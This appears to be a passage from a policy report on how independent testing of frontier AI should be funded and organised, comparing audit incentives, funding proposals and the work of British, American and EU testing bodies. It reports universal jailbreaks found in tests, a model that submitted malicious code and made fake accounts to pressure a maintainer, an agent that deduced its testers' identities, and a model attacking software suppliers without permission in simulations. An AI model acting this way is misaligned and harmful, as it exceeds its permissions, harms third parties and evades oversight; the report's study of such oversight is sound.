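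The four changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But readings reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries, and that backcheckers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

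Still, the old system is relevant to the design of AI audits. More than a quarter of its reports were false, even though its auditors were certified and rotated and could lose their licences.

### Rechecking an AI audit

AI auditors would have the same incentive to be lenient. If the six American companies hire and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the old Gujarat arrangement without its legal penalties.

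The remedy is harder to copy for AI. An engineer in Gujarat could sample the same outlet as the auditor and expect a similar reading. Testers have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and two honest testers may disagree. A government could instead check auditors by planting dangerous abilities in models, just as researchers could to compare two testing sites. In a 2012 theoretical paper cited by Duflo and colleagues, David Rahman recommends a similar contract, under which the employer secretly changes something and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Planted abilities would expose careless testing, but they would expose favouritism towards a client only if the auditor couldn't tell the planted model from the client's real one.

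Random checks also work better when there are many audits. A Gujarat team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit has a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one of the 15 gets one is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 96%

An AI auditor who tests four models a year would face only a 59 per cent chance of having at least one audit rechecked that year. Raising this to 96 per cent would mean rechecking 57 per cent of all audits, and a proper recheck might cost as much as the original test. Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has few testers, and they specialise, so a lottery could send a biology team to test a model's hacking skills. Choosing at random among the qualified testers would avoid this, if there is more than one.

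The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants, which is presumably why better information led to less pollution. Even so, about 30 per cent of the plants in the sample submitted no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit. A voluntary system for AI would probably miss more of the developers that most need testing.

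### Fees, funds and federal laboratories

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) comes closest to the Gujarat design. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits, and fund the system with fees from developers that opt in. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise.

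Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want developers to pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would select and pay the testers, and move them to a different company after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10m to $50m at 2025 levels. They compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits. Congress gave the US testing centre $10m for fiscal 2026, the same as one company's contribution at the low end of that range.

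But capital spending is a poor measure of risk. A developer that rents its processors has little capital spending and would pay little, no matter how dangerous its models were. Koivula and Tlaie also called donations unpredictable and insufficient, although METR's fundraising since then suggests that money is no longer the main constraint for the best-known testers.

A common fund weakens each developer's influence over the tester without removing it. If six developers contribute equally and one leaves, the fund loses a sixth of its income, whereas a tester with a single client would lose all of it. But if contributions are proportional to spending, one very large company could supply half the money and influence the tester by threatening to leave. A compulsory fee would remove that threat and bring in developers that would rather not take part.

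Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, concentrate on what auditors should be able to see. They want private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to examine model internals, training processes and governance records and to interview staff. They define four levels of assurance, from Level 1, which matches the best current practice, to Level 4, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They say that Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an official body to oversee the auditors. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Several of the authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

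*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the testers who work inside them, or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. A flat fee from the developer would meet the payment condition, but testers who want another contract may still have an incentive to write a mild report.

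The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The centres would add an outside technical check, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres wouldn't depend on developers' money, but they would still depend on the Department of Defense, which may want to use the same models.

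| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Federal clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors |
| Pooled fund | Developers, possibly with donors | Independent non-profit | Testers the fund approves |
| Frontier AI auditing | Undecided; the proposal seeks alternatives to payment by the developer | Standard terms would limit the developer's choice | Private companies and non-profits |
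| Federal research centres | Taxpayers | Department of Defense | Centres such as MITRE |

The proposals give less attention to who would own the tests and who would see the results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of accepting the developer's. A company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. The research-centre proposal would keep the hacking benchmarks classified. Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would own the tests, and they leave rules on transparency to later standards. None of the clearinghouse's four main recommendations concerns either issue.

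The contract should settle who owns the hidden test questions and who can see them before testing begins. If a private auditor owns the questions, a government that changes auditors can no longer compare new scores with old ones. If the developer receives the questions along with its report, it can train its models on them. The government could avoid both problems by buying the questions outright and licensing them to whichever auditor it uses, but it would then have to pay to replace them as they stop being useful.

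Developers can also pay in kind. Fortune (2026) reports that the European code of practice calls for developers to give external testers free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Free access covers the cost of running the model but not the testers' salaries, which are often the larger expense.

### Six hundred chemistry questions

Scale AI's DualChem benchmark shows how a government and a company can divide the work of writing a test. Its 600 questions cover subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as molecular design and synthesis. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that specialists selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models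 often identified that a question could be dangerous but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale AI wrote the test and does not publish its questions. Scale's policy head says the government should interpret the results and make any policy decisions. When Scale announced the agreement in February 2025, it described a different division of work, in which the government would create benchmarks and independent organisations would run them.

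Scale and the US testing centre produced DualChem under a cooperative research agreement. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and premises to such an agreement but not pay its partner, so taxpayers got a new test without buying it. But the government probably has less control than a paying customer would. It took 20 months from the announcement to the first benchmark, and Scale has its own reasons for choosing such projects. Scale also sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in it in 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for testers inside developers would rule out such ties. These ties matter less for a written test that others can inspect than for a confidential verdict on one of Meta's models.

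If the government commissioned benchmarks, as IFP proposes, it could require ownership of the questions and a delivery date. It could also hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only if the benchmark still distinguishes between leading models. Such a contract suits a product the government can describe in advance. A grant is better for research into new ways of measuring danger, because nobody can yet specify the result and the researcher needs to be free to change direction. But grants, like donations, can discourage findings the funder would dislike.

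### Which body for which test

Researchers tried to match testers to tasks in two earlier studies. *Who should develop which AI evaluations*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares four routes: a government writes the test, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside group, or leaves the work to an AI company. The report applies nine criteria in two steps. The first step identifies who is capable of writing a given test, based on matters such as skills and access to information. The second determines which of the capable candidates is suitable. An AI company may know most about its model and still be a poor choice because it has a stake in the score.

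In a 2024 study of public and private auditors, Merlin Stein and colleagues compared audits in nine industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They argue that the risks are large, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle tests that use only a model's answers, along with reviews of governance and security, which are routine in other industries. The researchers estimate that a public tester in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees.

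Stein's team reached this division by comparing industries, and it is close to the one that follows from Hart and colleagues' theory. Such comparisons can't show that an arrangement caused good results, but the agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring. That agreement also suggests that a government should be wary of hiring the same contractor for every kind of AI test.

### Crashed cars, new drugs and wind tunnels

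American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes the results. Insurers have good reason to want accurate tests because they pay for many of the injuries. The institute buys most of the cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the manufacturers' consent. A similar body could test AI models after release if insurers covered enough AI losses to care about the results. The Decoder's report on AVERI, the non-profit Brundage founded, says pressure from insurers and business customers could lead developers to accept audits without a legal requirement. But an insurer-funded body would need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and no insurer is likely to cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

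Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and these now cover more than half the cost of its work on human drugs. A company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, and it pays whether or not the agency approves the drug. But in return, the agency agreed to deadlines, and it negotiates new targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, a finding the agency disputed. Compulsory fees can thus pay for independent judgement, but their conditions need as much scrutiny as the amount.

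The US government began building wind tunnels around 1920, and a 1949 law funded large new ones that the government would run mainly for industry's use. Few companies could have justified the cost of such tunnels alone. Aircraft makers also wanted to find faults before anyone flew the aircraft, so the government could act as a supplier. AI developers similarly want to run some tests, such as whether a model writes reliable code. They may not want to run a test that could delay a release, and for that kind of test the drug regulator is the better precedent.

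### Sending developers the bill

Public funding faces an objection about fairness, in addition to the harm that taxes do to the economy. Developers create the risk and earn money from the models, so the price of their products should include the cost of testing. If taxpayers pay instead, they give the largest subsidy to the riskiest models, which need the most testing.

One response is to make developers liable for harm and let them buy as much testing as they think worthwhile. But a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $100bn of harm, the expected loss to society is $100m, but a developer with $10bn in assets has an expected loss of only $10m. A test that halves the risk is worth $50m to society and $5m to the developer, so the developer won't buy it if it costs $20m. It may also be difficult to prove which model caused the harm,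 which further reduces the incentive to test.

A compulsory levy better answers the argument that developers should pay. If the law sets the amount and an independent body spends it, the developer has no more control over the tester than any other taxpayer. The levy could rise with the time testers need, which would also give developers a reason to use that time sparingly, as a congestion charge does. Public testing is therefore compatible with the claim that developers should pay, which only counts against funding it through general taxation.

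Some costs would be hard to recover through fees. A foreign group that releases a model for anyone to download may have no income that the government can collect from. Better methods of measuring danger will help companies that don't exist yet and so can't be charged now. Secure premises have to be ready before any fees come in. The case for taxpayer funding is strongest for these costs, along with part of any fixed costs that fees don't cover. Public funding for a profitable company's routine tests, by contrast, would mainly save that company money.

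Critics of subsidies also worry that public money will protect the companies that already lead the market. Free government testing could do this if officials have time only for the largest developers, who can then show customers an official result that smaller rivals can't get. A flat fee may be worse, because a $2m test would take 0.02 per cent of revenue from a company earning $10bn and 20 per cent from one earning $10m. Desai similarly argues that private audits will leave gaps in the market if smaller firms can't afford them. Scaling the fee to revenue would solve most of this problem without exempting a small developer's dangerous model from testing.

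Accreditation can protect established auditors in the same way, by setting entry requirements that only they can meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the people their products affect. That could happen if a favourable report on a narrow set of questions became a defence in court against claims about issues the auditor never examined. A law that requires audits should therefore leave developers liable for whatever the auditors did not test.

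## What government-run testing has delivered

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests frontier AI models or pays others to do so. Britain's body has the most money, but developers can refuse to work with it. The EU's has the strongest legal powers but a much shorter record of testing. The American centre has a much smaller budget than Britain's and publishes less than it used to.

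### What Britain gets for £66 million a year

The AI Security Institute says it has £66m a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5bn, so a shortage of processors is unlikely to be its main constraint. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120m for the institute in October. Spread over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about 60 per cent.

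The institute's director reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. If the institute had spent £66m in each of its first two years, all of it on testing, each model would have cost about £4.4m to test. The real figure is probably well below that, because the institute also does research and gives grants.

The institute's work has had the most visible effect on safeguards. Beaumont writes that tests of biological misuse with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safety rules on almost any request. The institute reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model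 generations. In spring 2026, the staff took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

Nobody can say how much of the gain is due to the institute's work, because developers were also improving their safeguards on their own and there is no comparison group of models that the institute did not test. But it found major gaps in every leading model it tested, very likely including some that the developers' own safety teams had missed.

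A state tester can also draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model and how. This may help explain why Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because of its hacking capabilities. No other government body outside the United States had access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

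Between January and late October 2026, the AI Security Institute published about 40 blog posts. Only a handful mainly assess particular new models. One of these found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments need this figure to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a dangerous ability that a company now keeps on its own servers. Most of the other posts describe methods, experiments and free software, such as a tool that ends a test once the result is precise enough. Other testers can still use these after the models are out of date.

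However, the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Developers do not tell it how they train their leading models, and it has no power to stop a release. In 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe.

The institute also caused an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test with internet access on and the model's safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It already had reason to be careful, because in April it had described how an AI agent in one of its closed test environments worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of the operators was. Several developers had similar accidents in 2026, so this is weak evidence that public testers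 are more careless than private ones. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated the model's behaviour and tightened its security, though it said in October that more work remained.

### The American centre in 2026

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a separate system for judging how dangerous a model's hacking skills are. National security agencies write a classified benchmark with a classified threshold, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks the developer for up to 30 days with it before any "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, twice what METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Developers take part voluntarily.

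The House Science Committee voted unanimously in the same month to put the testing centre into law. Its bill would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the three sums under discussion would pay for very different centres:

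| Yearly budget | Specialists it could employ |
|---|---|
| $10m, the most the centre could receive in 2026 | 33 |
| $20m, the committee's bill | 67 |
| $100m, the amendment that its sponsor withdrew | 333 |

Only the last comes near the hundreds of employees that Merlin Stein and colleagues thought a public tester in the United States might need.

In July the centre and the British institute assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. The British institute published the result on its site. Since then, the public has learned less about the centre's work. CBS News reported in September that officials had completed a voluntary framework for frontier AI in August but had not published it. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, although NIST's separate grading service, AITE,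 posts the scores of every system it tests.

The centre's budget for 2027 is also uncertain. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The bill that covers NIST would provide $81.06bn for commerce, justice and science, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Even $100m for AI testing would be about an eighth of one per cent of that. A stopgap law keeps the government running until 11 December, and funding levels remain unsettled, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Such laws normally hold agencies to about the previous year's spending, which makes it hard for a small centre to plan an expansion.

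### What secrecy does to a public good

Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret. A published hacking test could teach attackers, and developers could train on it. A developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A benchmark may also reveal what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, and a report on an unreleased model may contain trade secrets.

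Secrecy nevertheless changes what taxpayers get for their money. A classified result is still non-rival, because one cleared official can read it without preventing others from doing so. But it is now excludable, because officials decide who can see the results that taxpayers fund. This makes it a club good rather than a public good.

The loss can be large. In the earlier example of five hospitals, 9 units of testing cost 450 and are worth 495 to each hospital that sees the results. If all five see them, the net benefit is 5 × 495 − 450 = 2,025. If only one does, it falls to 495 − 450 = 45. The best amount of testing for a single hospital would be 5 units, so a government that classifies everything should also want to buy less.

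For safety tests this overstates the damage, because a secret result still protects everyone if the few people who see it act on it. The public-good argument then depends on the developer fixing the flaw. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, and they can't correct the testers' mistakes. Legislators have the same problem when they set the budget, because they can't easily choose between $20m and $100m for a centre whose findings are mostly secret.

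Some information needs secrecy much more than the rest. Hidden test questions and working attacks should stay secret, at least until the developer has fixed the flaw. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often report them privately and publish the details later, and the British institute has studied how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. An attacker would gain very little from a list of the models a government has tested, with the dates and length of access, or from the rules for choosing trusted partners. Companies can't find out how to qualify as partners, even though early access would help them defend their networks, so the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria. A voluntary framework that tells developers how to cooperate should be among the easiest documents to release.

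### Legal powers in Brussels

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, a power that the British and American testers lack. It can use this power to evaluate a model when the developer has provided insufficient information, or to investigate a systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act covers companies that place a model on the European market, so it is less clear that the office could demand access to a model months before release.

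The office has bought much of its expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9m of technical help with AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five cover risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. The total is about an eighth of the British institute's annual funding.

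Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's theory suggests that this approach will work better for the test software, which a buyer can check against a description, than for the search for dangerous abilities. The office therefore needs enough of its own specialists to notice poor work.

### The total, the best and the weakest

Much of the benefit of one government's testing goes to other countries. If British testers find a flaw in an American model and the developer fixes it, people in Brazil and Japan are safer too. How much each country should contribute depends on how the separate efforts combine, a question that the economist Jack Hirshleifer took up in 1983. He distinguished three cases, in which x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the contributions and G is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys:

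Total effort: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Best shot: G = the largest x

Weakest link: G = the smallest x

Samuelson's public goods are of the total-effort kind. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a circular island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. For the best shot, he imagined several antimissile batteries firing at one incoming missile. If the most accurate battery hits it, the others weren't needed.

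The British and American budgets show how much the distinction matters. At the exchange rate of May 2026, $10m was worth about £7.5m. Money is only a rough measure of effort, but suppose that somebody offers one of the two testers another £7.5m a year:

| The benefit depends on | Now | Extra money goes to the US | Extra money goes to the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | £73.5m | £81m | £81m |
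| Best shot | £66m | £66m | £73.5m |
| Weakest link | £7.5m | £15m | £7.5m |

AI testing contains all three cases. The search for a specific flaw in a model is close to a best-shot good, because once one team finds the flaw and the developer fixes it, other teams no longer need to look for it. But a weaker team that makes different mistakes will sometimes catch what the strongest team missed. Coverage depends on total effort, because there are more models, languages and kinds of danger than one institute can test, and each extra team can take on some of them.

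Security depends on the weakest link. If ten institutes hold the same hidden questions, the questions are only as safe as the most careless institute keeps them. The same is true of control over open models, because a developer in a country with no testing can release a dangerous model that people everywhere can download, however thorough the tests are elsewhere.

The incentives also differ. When only the best shot counts, a small country gains almost nothing by building a lesser version of the British institute, and it will be tempted to wait for the British results. It would do better to help fund the leading team, if that team shares its findings. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that the British institute announced with outside partners, is a precedent in research funding. By February 2026 it had raised £27m and chosen 60 projects. Hirshleifer thought that voluntary contributions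 work better for weakest-link goods, since no one can leave the job to a neighbour. But a poor country may be unable to afford its share, and then rich countries have an interest in paying for it.

### Who ran the models in joint tests

The international network of government institutes is the main attempt to share this work, and Adan and colleagues examined who controlled it. They began with Africa, where they assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and kept 12 projects, dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers separately judged who designed each test, who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access, and whether the African participants could have repeated the work and published it freely. They then settled their disagreements by discussion.

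The results might have reflected a lack of money. To check, the researchers applied the same questions to all ten members of the network, most of which are rich countries, in its three published joint tests (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025). The United States skipped the last test, which left 29 records, each covering one institute in one test.

In every test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the February 2025 test of models in ten languages, Singapore ran everything on its own platform and wrote the guide that the other members used to mark the answers. Australia also ran models in both of the later tests, as did France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office in July 2025. Four institutes that were not leading contributed substantially to the design of the July test, and all of them except Kenya ran models.

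This arrangement has a drawback where the leaders lack local knowledge. In July 2025 the automatic scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and the Kenyan staff who could have spotted errors in Kiswahili worked with scoring tools the leaders had built. Adan and colleagues accept that they can't show from their records that this division of work caused the errors. AI judges often do worse in languages with little training data, whoever runs them. But a best-shot approach to testing relies on the strongest team being strongest at everything, which was not the case here.

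The study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The report on the first test names only its leaders, so the other members' part in it is unknown. Two of the three joint tests are also among the 12 African projects, so the second half of the study is not an independent check on the first.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including the scoring. Direct access would cost little for models already on sale, since any institute can buy it and run the harness itself. It is harder to justify for unreleased models because of the risk of leaks. The researchers also want multi-year funding. All 12 African projects ran on temporary grants, credits or other short-term arrangements. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a mandate of several years, but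 the researchers found no public record of dedicated computing power.

No record was found of a joint test by the network after July 2025. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared good practice, which is useful but does not commit them to any testing. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that two institutes with similar skills can work together more easily than ten.

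### Pay limits, stopgap budgets and new masters

Public testers depend on whoever is in power. In July 2026, a new British prime minister split up the department that housed the AI Security Institute, as the Institute for Government describes, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This closeness to the centre of government may help the institute get its warnings heard, but it also makes it easier for ministers to influence its work. The danger of political influence is more immediate in the United States, where staff at the country's testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office.

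A government may also want other things from the companies whose models it tests. The British budget package that gave the institute £120m also included up to £200m in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The credits don't go to the testers, and the laboratory may do valuable work, but ministers now have more to lose from a dispute with two of the companies whose models the institute tests.

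Hiring has been less of a problem than critics of government might expect, at least in Britain. The institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It grew even though only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Few candidates will accept sacrifices like that. In the United States, the House committee's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the proposal.

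Private testers have most of the same weaknesses in another form:

| Weakness | Public testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure over findings | Comes from ministers and officials | Comes from clients and donors |
| Staff | Limits on pay and numbers | Freer to raise pay, but with close ties to developers |
| Money | Can change with each budget or election | Can end with a contract or a donor's interest |
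| Secrecy | Classification, and developers' trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements with developers |
| Access to unreleased models | Mostly voluntary | Voluntary |

Testers depend on voluntary access because of the law, not because of public ownership, as Europe's legal powers show. For now, even the well-funded British institute relies on voluntary cooperation. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was testing the latest generation of models in October after work with developers and the US government. That wording suggests access to American models may now depend on the US government as well as on the companies. Ministers are also considering how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. If reporting became compulsory, testers would learn about some failures without needing a developer's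 permission.

Political pressure tends to affect all the public testers in a country at once, but it affects foreign institutes and private groups less. In autumn 2026, when the American centre was no longer publishing its research, the British institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. METR, a private group, was also still publishing its own assessments of American models.
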